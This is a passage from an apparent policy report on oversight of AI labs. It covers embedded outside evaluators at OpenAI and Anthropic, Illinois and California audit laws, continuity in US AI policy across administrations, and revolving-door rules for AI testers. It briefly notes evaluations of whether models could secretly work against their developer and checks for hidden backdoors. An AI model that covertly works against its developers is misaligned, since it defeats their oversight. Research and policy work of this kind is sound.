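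Anthropic's terms for METR are much better. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, excluding user data, legal matters and the design of the models. METR will decide what to publish, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only information in categories set beforehand. Anthropic told Reuters that it would give evaluators new to the company less freedom and that it reserved the right to approve their reports. The evaluators with the least experience of the lab, who may be the least inclined to share its outlook, will therefore have the least independence.

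OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Their terms, as Mowshowitz quotes and describes them, are narrower than Altman's promise:

| Evaluator | Agreed work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people check for four months whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; what employees say needs confirmation before publication |
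| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but judged that the evaluators did not get employee-level access. They can't read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the company limits whom they can talk to. He also noted that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman had promised.

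The short terms make evaluators unlikely to grow too attached to the company, which is the risk that rotating inspectors is usually meant to reduce. But Apollo's team may leave just as it learns which documents to ask for and which explanations to doubt. OpenAI plans a second, eight-week assessment with Transluce in early 2027, and if the same people return, they will bring some of that knowledge with them.

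A lab can also hire the evaluators or buy their whole company. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A sale would have moved the whole team to the lab without anyone applying for a job. It is unclear whether the agreements stop individual evaluators from joining OpenAI when their work ends.

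The labs worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the labs had discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That bar would protect secrets, but it would weaken oversight in such a small field, because an evaluator who has seen how several labs handle the same problem can tell when one of them is being careless. Employees might also speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague is watching.

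### What state audit laws require

Illinois has gone further than any other American state by making outside audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the act's safety-planning and reporting rules. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

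The act does not define a financial interest. Owning shares clearly counts, but a partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic might not. The act also does not limit job moves between the auditor and the developer, but it requires each report to name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. If developers do not redact the names, researchers could use them to find out how many auditors later joined the companies they had audited.

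Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, though a developer can make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer then publishes a redacted report and sends the same version to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Officials might therefore be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. The act does require developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they can without revealing what they removed.

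Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits or be too close to the labs. A shortage of auditors makes strict independence rules both harder to satisfy and more important, because a developer unhappy with a report has few other auditors to choose from, and an auditor that loses a client has few other developers to work for.

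California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, sets stricter rules about jobs for audits that other California laws require, but does not require any audits itself. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state from 2029. Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An auditing firm also may not assign someone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit.

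According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law lets them start the day after the audit ends. They can't discuss the job beforehand, but an auditor who knows that a lab is hiring can still hope for an offer. If AI auditors behave like the patent examiners who were generous to likely employers, the law will prevent the most obvious deals but miss much of the bias.

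Licensed accountants are exempt from California's independence rules if they comply with their profession's own. That exemption will probably matter most for large accounting firms. These firms have long experience with independence rules, but many also sell consulting services to technology companies, so the staff who check an AI developer's safety controls may have colleagues who are trying to win that developer's business.

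## Why do opposing administrations share assumptions about AI?

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. In June his Commerce Secretary renamed the government's testing centre, but it kept asking developers for their models and testing whether the models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, as it had under Biden. Nearly all the political appointees had changed, so the assumptions behind this work must have survived in some other way. Long-serving officials may have passed them on, companies may have persuaded both administrations, or both administrations may have drawn the same conclusion from the same facts.

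### What lasted from 2017 to 2026

Four assumptions recur in the three administrations' orders, strategies and export rules, though not equally strongly.

| Assumption | First Trump administration | Biden administration | Second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the main rival | The 2017 National Security Strategy calls China a competitor; a 2019 order seeks to protect American AI from rivals | Export rules of 2022 aim to keep advanced computing from China's military | The AI Action Plan of 2025 has the title *Winning the Race* |
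| Private companies build the leading models | The 2019 order supports research and opens federal data to outsiders | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments in 2023 | The 2025 plan promises to remove rules that slow developers |
| Testing is voluntary | No federal tests of general-purpose models; guidance of 2020 favours voluntary standards | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside compulsory reporting | Agreements with more companies; an order of June 2026 rules out licensing |
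| The government should limit chip exports | Limits on sales to the Chinese company Huawei | Limits on advanced AI chips for all of China | In 2025, some older chips allowed but not the newest |

The agreement about China is the oldest and clearest. Agreement on voluntary testing is much more recent and covers only two administrations, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022 and the first Trump administration had few models of this kind to test.

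The job of arranging voluntary AI testing with developers passed from the Biden administration to the Trump administration almost unchanged. In October 2024, Biden's national security memorandum on AI made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers for this testing. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a new beginning. But it gave CAISI the same role and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators.

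### What changed

Biden's system was partly mandatory. His order of October 2023 required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations to report the training and their safety test results to the government. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Trump's repeal ended the requirement, along with a long list of instructions about discrimination, workers' rights and privacy.

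The testing centre's priorities changed along with its name. In his memorandum, Biden had told it to examine whether models could behave maliciously on their own or automate the creation of other dangerous models. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce mentioned neither, and told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" and to look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' systems. The risks the department named were only examples, so the testers may have continued some of the older work.

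The Trump administration changed its chip export policy more than once in 2025. In April the Commerce Department tightened controls on China by requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which in effect stopped sales there. In May it dropped a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In July it said it would grant the H20 licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for 25 per cent.

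The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also broke with earlier practice. Previous administrations had argued with technology companies over military work, but had normally reserved the supply-chain risk label for foreign suppliers. Yet the dispute confirmed one of the older assumptions, because part of the Pentagon's complaint was that it had come to depend on a private developer's model.

Most of what Trump kept concerned national security, and most of what he dropped concerned domestic regulation. Any explanation of the continuity has to account for this difference.

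### Long-serving officials and old habits

In *National Security and Double Government*, Glennon (2014) tried to explain why Barack Obama kept so many of George W. Bush's security policies after criticising them as a candidate. Obama ended torture, but he kept the prison at Guantánamo Bay open and ordered six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush had. Glennon named 16 senior officials who served both presidents, including Defense Secretary Robert Gates and FBI director Robert Mueller.

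Glennon's theory comes from Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1867 that Britain had "dignified" institutions, such as the monarchy, that impressed the public and "efficient" ones, such as the Cabinet, that governed. Glennon argued that the American president, Congress and courts have become largely dignified on security matters, and that several hundred officials at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make the real decisions. He thought these officials were responding openly to the incentives of their posts, not plotting.

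Such an incentive could work in AI policy. An official who loosens a chip control risks blame if the chips turn up in a Chinese weapon, but if she keeps it, few people will blame her for a sale that never took place. Her successor will face the same choice, so the policy could continue after she leaves.

The theory also fits the survival of the security parts of Biden's policy, but it does not easily explain how quickly other policies changed. A president with only nominal control could not have ended compulsory reporting on his first day or allowed sales of the H20 despite objections from people who wanted it banned. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* makes a similar objection about foreign policy, noting that the White House led recent changes in policy towards Iran, Israel and Cuba.

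The political scientist Patrick Porter put more weight on ideas. In the Belfer Center's *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy* (2018), he argued that Washington has pursued "primacy", or unrivalled power, for decades because its foreign policy experts treat it as obviously right. These experts move between government, universities, think tanks and company boards. They dismiss alternatives to primacy as foolish or isolationist, and debate only how to keep it.

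Porter described a staffing problem for presidents who want to change policy. Experienced people will defend the existing policy, newcomers may be incompetent, and a mixture of the two may be incoherent. Bill Clinton promised change and took office just after the Soviet Union collapsed, yet his administration kept a very large military and enlarged NATO after little debate. Porter thought Trump's first 18 months followed the same pattern, despite Trump's threats to break up alliances.

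Porter's account fits the argument over chips fairly well. Officials who wanted to block sales of the H20 chip said it would help China catch up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by saying they would make Chinese developers depend on American technology. Both sides assumed the United States should stay ahead.

This is also a weakness, because almost any change can count as a new way of seeking the same goal. Anyone using the theory needs to state in advance what would contradict it. Porter's *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed* (2018), the longer article behind his brief, argues that real change would require large shocks and a president prepared to bear the political consequences. The American government would clearly have changed its goal if it agreed to let China catch up in AI, but not if it only sold China a slightly better chip.

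### Shared outlook and influence from companies

Cultural capture needs no bargain. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, described three ways it could happen. Officials are more likely to accept a view from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. All three apply if a bank's lawyer went to the same law school as an official, earns several times as much, and has children at the same school as the official's children.

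Kwak relied partly on psychology experiments. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a quiz but effectively at random, and other players then offered them more money. In another, members of the Swiss military trusted people from their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. These experiments show that group and status can affect small decisions, but not how much either affects a government's policy on chips.

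The revolving door can strengthen the sense among regulators and industry staff that they belong to one group. Kwak noted that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. He argued that with so much movement, regulators and industry representatives were the same people at different points in their careers. He contrasted this with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits often join because they want to protect the environment. AI testing offices could resemble either the financial regulators or the EPA, since many of their specialists come from AI labs, but some of them left the labs because they were worried about the risks of AI.

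Kwak also admitted that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because officials can always give other reasons for their beliefs. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak 2016), he described what he thought was a rare clear case. A senior lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for leniency towards people at Goldman Sachs, saying that such defendants were good people who had done one bad thing. Even there, Kwak accepted that the agency might have had trouble winning a broader case.

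Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for similar influence in AI policy. They conducted 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two were with current or former congressional staff, and none with anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose models.

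In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way that companies influence policy. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or steered discussions into technical details where they had the advantage. In nine interviews, experts mentioned companies' control of information, such as the limited disclosures about OpenAI's GPT-4. In seven, they mentioned cultural capture through status. Some said that politicians wanted to be close to admired chief executives or deferred to the people who build the technology.

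These results only partly support Kwak. No interviewee said regulators identified with the AI industry the way he had described in finance, and most did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The experts also suggested 14 different goals for regulation, and it is hard to say companies have turned policy against the public interest when informed people disagree so much about what that interest is.

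The interviewers showed experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most, so the answers reflect what the experts found plausible. Fifteen experts may be right that companies talk about an arms race, but they cannot know whether an official would have worried about China without that talk. All the interviews took place during Biden's presidency, so they cannot show that the same influence worked on his successor.

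Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways in which companies can capture policy and looked for them in 100 news articles. Their own group had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

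The most common argument for looser regulation, that rules stifle innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. The revolving door came up in 10, six of them about the United States. It appeared in 24 per cent of the articles that the researchers had gathered themselves, but in 5 per cent of the Reuters sample.

Two people read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences until they agreed. This is a reasonable way to classify complicated reports, but the final count reflects a good deal of judgement.

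The researchers' definition of capture matters more here. Their list includes "government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat industry positions while giving other views little weight. If a Democratic official and a Republican official both say that America must beat China, the method could count both statements as signs of capture, even if each official reached that view independently. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Articles from their third period, early 2025, had about three capture mechanisms each, up from two in the earlier periods. The increase coincided with Trump's return, but also with a different summit and different news.

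### Fellowships and shared training

Outside funders can spread a common outlook by training the people who advise politicians. The best-known American example in AI is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places AI and biosecurity specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its placements last one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic account by a group that advises donors, says the aim is to give government the technical expertise it lacks.

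Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the programme was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mainly finance. Bordelon wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to put catastrophic AI risks at the top of the agenda. That could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

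The fellows worked for senators from both parties. According to a passage from Politico's report reproduced in The New American, three senators who led work on AI legislation, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because fellows were working on policies in which their funder had an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported Horizon's reply that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Both statements could be true, because a programme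 can avoid asking about people's opinions and still attract applicants who share its founders' concerns, since those people are the most likely to have studied the subject.

The small number of institutions makes overlap likely. Before Jason Matheny led RAND, he founded a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University. He also once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner, and Horizon fellows have worked at both Georgetown and RAND. Kevin Wei, who led the interview study, had a fellowship at RAND when the study was published. People in this network will have read much of the same research, and a senator who wants a second opinion may get it from someone who trained in the same place as the first adviser.

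However, Horizon cannot be the origin of the assumptions about China, because it began in 2022, three years after Trump's first AI order. Senators also choose whether to host a fellow, and Heinrich was interested in AI before Horizon existed, having helped to found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. If the fellowships were very powerful, the second Trump administration would probably have kept catastrophic risk, the network's main concern, near the top of its agenda. It kept the tests for biological and chemical weapons but rejected much of the language of AI safety.

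A fair test would compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one. If the first group then introduced different bills or asked different questions at hearings, the fellow would be a likely reason. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### The same pressures, information or good reasons

Opposing administrations could share assumptions about AI because they face the same circumstances. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and every president since has had to respond to it, whoever his advisers were. Private companies also own the leading models, so a government that wants to test one without passing a law has to ask its developer for access.

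But governments can respond to these pressures differently. The European Union faced the same companies and wrote binding rules, while testing in Britain stayed voluntary after Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. Birhane and colleagues note that Britain has delayed its AI bill and that the European Commission has taken up industry's call to simplify the AI Act before fully implementing it. Companies make similar arguments to all these governments, so their influence could explain some of the similarities, as could fear of losing investment.

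Information from companies is harder to separate from good judgement, because officials need that information to judge well. If developers disclose little about a model, two administrations with opposite politics may make the same mistake.

Agreement between opposing administrations is good evidence only if they had separate sources. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, such as whether current models could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the two judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right rises to 84 per cent. If both accept the same company's answer, they will always agree, and the chance stays at 70 per cent.

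Some evidence suggests that the second Trump administration used its own judgement about testing. It had political reasons to close an office that Biden had founded, and it harshly criticised that office's past, but it kept the office and signed agreements with more developers. Trump's order of June 2026 on early access to the most capable models went further. An administration that moves towards its opponents' policy as models become more capable is probably responding to what the models can do, though it learned this partly from the companies that built them.

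### Did policy follow the people?

If people carry these assumptions, policy should change when they leave and hold when they stay. The available episodes point in different directions.

| Episode | The people | The policy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | New president and White House staff | Compulsory reporting ended |
| National-security testing, 2024 to 2026 | New Commerce Secretary and several new heads of the centre | Continued |
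| H20 sales to China, April to August 2025 | Same president, Commerce Secretary and White House AI adviser | Stopped, then allowed |
| Preference for light regulation, 2019 and 2025 | Trump and his technology adviser Michael Kratsios in both terms | Much the same |

The H20 reversal is the strongest evidence against explanations that depend on staff. The same senior people blocked the chip and then approved it within about three months. The change could have come from Nvidia's chief executive lobbying Trump in the meantime, or from the government's negotiations over Chinese exports of rare-earth minerals, which American industry needs.

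The reason testing continued is less clear. It survived new leaders, which suggests that it did not depend on them, but Paul Christiano and an unknown number of junior staff stayed and may have sustained it. NIST lost about a sixth of its workforce in 2025, which might have weakened the testing if it had depended only on long-serving staff, yet the centre expanded its agreements the next year. However, the losses may have largely spared the centre's own experienced staff.

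The testing episode also has different implications for each theory. Porter and Kwak would expect assumptions to weaken when the people who hold them leave, unless their replacements already share them. Under Glennon's theory, policy can stay the same even after all the staff change, as long as the posts carry the same incentives. Continuity after a mass departure would therefore count against cultural capture of the old staff, but not against Glennon's theory.

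Researchers could learn more from what appointees said before they took office. An appointee who was already writing about a race with China as an investor or professor did not learn the idea from career officials. If several appointees adopted it only after months in government, researchers could start with their briefings and then check how much of the material came from AI companies.

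## What do limits on changing jobs achieve?

A US government tester may usually leave to work for the company whose model she has just tested. Federal law requires her to recuse herself from work affecting the company while she discusses the job, and after she leaves it limits what she may say to the government on the company's behalf. British and EU rules can delay when an official starts the new job, though their penalties are weaker.

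### A tester with an offer from OpenAI

Suppose a career scientist at the American testing centre led the tests of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI now wants to hire her.

Under Section 208 of Title 18, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, an official who is negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of any matter that would directly and predictably affect the company's finances, as if they were her own. The ethics regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require the same of an employee who is seeking a job but not yet negotiating. For example, she must recuse herself once she sends OpenAI her CV, or gives any answer except a refusal when it approaches her about a job. If she sends a CV unprompted and hears nothing, the duty normally lapses after two months.

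OpenAI could argue that a voluntary test has no direct effect on its finances, because the centre cannot block a model. A cautious ethics officer would tell her to step aside anyway, since a bad result might delay a launch.

Officials who file public financial disclosure reports must tell an ethics official about job negotiations within three business days, according to CustomsMobile's *Notification requirements for public financial disclosure report filers*. Most filers are senior, so the rule may not cover an ordinary tester.

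Recusal affects only an official's future work. If she softened a report six months ago because she hoped for a job offer, recusal does not change that report.

Once she leaves, Section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code bars her for life from trying to influence federal officials on OpenAI's behalf over any "particular matter" that involved specific parties and in which she took part personally and substantially. Her test of OpenAI's model probably qualifies, so she could not ask the centre to withdraw the finding. The ban might also cover a test of OpenAI's next model, depending on how far the facts and issues overlapped.

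A general testing standard involves no specific party, so on her first day at OpenAI she could lobby the centre about a standard she had helped to write.

For two years, the ban also covers matters that were pending under her official responsibility during her last year in government, even if she never worked on them. This would affect her if she had supervised other testers.

The law bars former senior staff from contacting their old agency about any official business for one year, and it defines senior staff mainly by pay. The threshold is 86.5 per cent of the salary for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. In 2025 that was about $195,200 in basic pay, which excludes any supplement for local living costs. General Schedule pay stopped at almost the same figure even with the supplement included, so the ban misses nearly all ordinary testers.

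Limits on contacting a former agency may be narrow even for senior officials. FindLaw's copy of the regulations lists NIST and the export-control bureau as separate parts of the Commerce Department. A senior NIST manager who joined OpenAI could therefore call the export-control bureau the next day, unless she had worked on the same matter.

### What she may still do

The lifetime ban allows her to help OpenAI behind the scenes, according to a guide by the Department of the Interior. She could tell her new colleagues which of the centre's tests are hardest to pass, prepare them for a meeting and suggest arguments for them to make. She could not attend the meeting if it concerned the model she had tested, because being physically present counts as an appearance even if she says nothing, under the regulations in CustomsMobile's copy.

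She would still have to protect classified information. But Section 207 does not stop her from using what she remembers about how her old office works, which may be what OpenAI values most.

An exception for scientific and technological information could matter a great deal in AI testing. If the centre sets up suitable procedures, a former tester may contact it solely to supply such information. She could explain how the model she once tested was built, but could not argue for a more lenient verdict. A company can still influence a verdict through the facts it chooses to explain, so the centre would need to watch these contacts closely.

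A separate procurement law bars some former officials from accepting pay from a contractor for a year. It covers officials who had certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million, such as choosing the winner, leading the technical evaluation or managing the programme. Testing agreements are not purchases, so the law would not apply to her. It could apply to a Pentagon official who had led the technical evaluation for a large OpenAI contract. This law also has a gap, because it lets a former official work for a division of the same company that does not make the same or similar products as the division responsible for the contract.

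### Temporary staff, senior officials and ethics pledges

If our tester were a special government employee, the recusal rules and the lifetime ban would still apply, but the one-year ban would not if she had served fewer than 60 days in her last year, whatever her rate of pay. An adviser who works one day a week would therefore be exempt from the one-year ban, because she serves only about 52 days a year.

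The law is stricter for a company's employee on loan to an agency under one federal exchange scheme. For a year after she returns to the company, she may not even advise anyone about a contract with that agency. Section 207 can therefore restrict behind-the-scenes work, though it mostly does not.

Senior defence officials face additional limits. Under the ordinary one-year ban, a former second-in-command of the Navy may not contact the Secretary of the Navy but may contact the Secretary of Defense, according to an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). Congress narrowed that gap in 2017 by barring three- and four-star officers and their civilian equivalents from lobbying the Defense Department for two years after leaving, and one- and two-star officers for one year. The ban also covers helping others prepare their lobbying. Many senior officials must also get a written ethics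 opinion before taking pay from a defence contractor within two years of leaving.

For two years after leaving office, cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff may not contact their old agency or any official on the Executive Schedule, anywhere in the executive branch.

Presidents Clinton, Obama, Trump and Biden each added to these rules with an ethics pledge that political appointees had to sign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021). Biden's pledge barred appointees from lobbying senior officials for the rest of his administration, according to a Department of the Interior summary. It also extended the one-year ban to two years.

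No such pledge appears to be in force now. Trump revoked Biden's pledge on returning to office and had not replaced it by February 2026 (Headley, 2026, *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse*). As of August 2026, the Office of Government Ethics' published list of guidance included nothing about a new one. Without a pledge, appointees are subject to the same post-employment rules as other officials (Akin Gump, *Ethics Changes for Trump Administration Appointees*).

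Pledges are also easy to cancel. Trump's first pledge included a five-year lobbying ban, and he cancelled the pledge as he left office in 2021. In 2023 he promised to bar federal officials from taking jobs at companies they regulate, which would stop our tester's move, but Headley found that he had not acted on that promise.

### Who enforces the limits?

Breaking Section 207 can lead to a year in prison, or five years if the violation is wilful. A court can also impose a civil penalty of $50,000 or the amount the person was paid, whichever is larger (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023, *Closing the Revolving Door*).

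Prosecution is unlikely, though. *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs* (Dylus-Yukins and Payne, 2026) uses official data to show that agencies referred 141 possible criminal ethics violations to the Justice Department in 2025, and that the department declined to prosecute 94 per cent of them. Dylus-Yukins and Payne work for the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group. Treasury made 81 of the referrals. The other 60 are close to the yearly average of 56 under Biden, so most of the government was not reporting many more possible violations than before. The paper gives no earlier rate of refusals for comparison, and some cases may have been too weak to prosecute.

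Most officials who follow the rules do so because somebody has explained them. The executive branch lost 274 full-time ethics officials in 2025, and the number at the White House fell from 18 to 4. A tester who asks whether she is allowed to discuss a job may now wait longer for an answer. Agencies also issued 249 waivers of the criminal conflict-of-interest rules, about twice the yearly average for 2021 to 2024.

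### Britain and the European Union

Under the British government's business appointment rules, a UK AISI tester with an offer from OpenAI would have to apply to her department before accepting, because she had dealt with the company as an official. The department could approve the job, delay it or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying the government.

Until October 2025, the independent Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on applications from ministers and the most senior officials. Critics had long objected that it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government closed it and split its work between the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which handles the most senior civil servants. The change made little difference to ordinary testers, because their departments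 already decided their applications.

If the tester worked in the EU AI Office, Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations would require her to tell the Commission about any new job she planned to take within two years of leaving. If the job related to her last three years of work and might conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission could forbid it or impose conditions. The Commission has 30 working days to decide, and if it doesn't reply by then, the job counts as approved. The article also covers contract agents, whom the AI Office relies on for technical work.

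| | United States | United Kingdom | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress sets the limits; ethics officials advise and the Justice Department prosecutes | The department, for most staff | The Commission |
| Main restriction | Contact with government | The job, contact with government, or both | The job, contact with institutions, or both |
| How long | One year, two years or life | Normally one year; two for ministers and the most senior officials | Up to two years; senior officials normally face a 12-month lobbying ban |
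| Penalty | Prison, fines or civil penalties | None in statute; the government expects ministers to repay severance after a serious breach | Disciplinary action, which can reduce a pension |

The European rules allow more judgement. The Commission could let a tester join a university at once but make her wait before joining a lab whose model she was still testing. The results then depend on the deciding official, who may dislike telling a well-regarded colleague that she can't take a better-paid job.

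### Do the limits change how officials behave?

The first of two studies by Law and Long, *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (2012), suggests that limits do little. American states introduced revolving-door laws at different times, so Law and Long compared electricity prices, which state commissions regulate, between states that had such laws and states that did not yet have them. If commissioners had been favouring power companies in the hope of jobs, a law restricting those jobs should have lowered prices.

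The comparison covers 1960 to 1996. The laws applied to many kinds of state employee and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so states probably did not pass them because of electricity prices. After a law passed, industrial electricity prices grew more slowly for about three years and then returned to their earlier trend. Law and Long found no effect on prices for homes or shops.

Commissions may eventually have had to let power companies recover rising costs. Factory owners may also have gained because they were organised enough to press their case once the power companies had less influence. Limits on one industry's influence can therefore help another interest group more than the public.

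Kalmenovitz and colleagues found clearer effects in the federal government, using pay records for 22 million people who worked there between 2004 and 2021. The one-year ban applies to officials paid at or above a fixed salary, so those who want to keep their options open have a reason to stay just below it.

In 33 agencies, salaries clustered just under the threshold. An estimated 49 per cent of regulators in these agencies kept their salaries below it, giving up about $6,400 in pay. They tended to have earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but accepted fewer promotions as they neared the threshold. A ban that applies only to senior staff may therefore discourage capable people from taking senior posts.

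Pay can cluster below the threshold for other reasons, such as a nearby salary cap. The SEC is a useful test case because its staff were exempt from the one-year ban until 2013. Their salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

The change at the SEC is also the best evidence about behaviour in office. Once the ban applied, lawyers paid above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, which suggests that the hope of a job had been making some of them lenient. This can be true even though deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for law firms had been tougher than average. Law firms may hire the toughest lawyers even if every lawyer would be a little tougher without the prospect of such a job.

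Longer bans may add little. In the economic model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues built from their results, extending the one-year ban to two years reduces leniency by only 0.5 per cent, and abolishing the ban increases it by 1.7 per cent. Drexel LeBow's summary of another version of the paper gives an increase of almost 3 per cent for abolition. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay down, and partly because they can still give advice behind the scenes.

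A delay may not remove much temptation. If a tester expects to spend four years at a lab, a six-month wait shortens that time by only about an eighth, so she can still expect most of the reward.

### Do bans keep good people out of government?

*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that utility commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. The laws seem to have limited later jobs, as intended, but may also have left commissions with less experience. The study compares states, and those that pass such laws may differ in other ways that affect whom they appoint.

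Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that fewer new candidates entered politics after a state restricted what its legislators could do when they left office. In one version of the research, the fall was about 15 per cent, and sitting legislators became 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election, presumably because leaving had become less attractive.

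That second result is the opposite of what Law and Long found for commissioners. A ban could therefore lengthen or shorten service, depending on the post. The risk for an AI office is that a ban might keep current staff a little longer but deter new specialists from applying.

In the federal model, extending the ban to two years reduces the supply of staff by only 0.13 per cent. But this estimate covers the whole government, where many employees have no prospect of a job with a company they regulate. An AI tester can expect such offers, often at over $100,000 a year more than she earns, so a long ban would cost her much more than it would cost them.

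In a small office, one tester may have examined models from every leading developer. A rule that barred her from working for any of them for two years would leave her few options, such as a university, a nonprofit or a smaller company. By the time she could join a leading lab, much of what she knew about its models would be out of date.

Elisabeth Kempf, who studied credit analysts, warned in Chicago Booth's article that a cooling-off period for financial regulators might do harm by limiting their career prospects. Thomas Wollmann generally supported slowing the revolving door, but agreed that a government recruiting legal experts only from its own ranks would have few candidates. There are even fewer experts in testing advanced AI.

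The case for waiting periods is stronger for senior officials with power over contracts, exports or policy. In the published version of their study, Emery and Faccio found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left within the past two years. They attribute this mainly to the officials' knowledge, so a two-year wait might also deprive companies of legitimate expertise, but it would at least cover the period when an official's contacts are most up to date.

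Many former officials already wait two years or more before joining a large company. Asaf Eckstein and two colleagues examined 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies, the largest listed American firms, and reported the results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2025. Of the 495 who had come from government, over a third had joined less than two years after leaving. Only 128 had moved to a company in the sector they had worked in as officials. Eckstein and his colleagues argue that limits should vary with the agency and the new role. For AI, that would justify a longer wait for an official who negotiated a lab's contract and then became its chief lobbyist than for a tester who left to do safety research.

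### Alternatives to long bans

Other remedies could reduce favouritism or keep experienced staff without closing off a career. Few researchers have tested them in offices like these, so the table gives a judgement of their likely effects.

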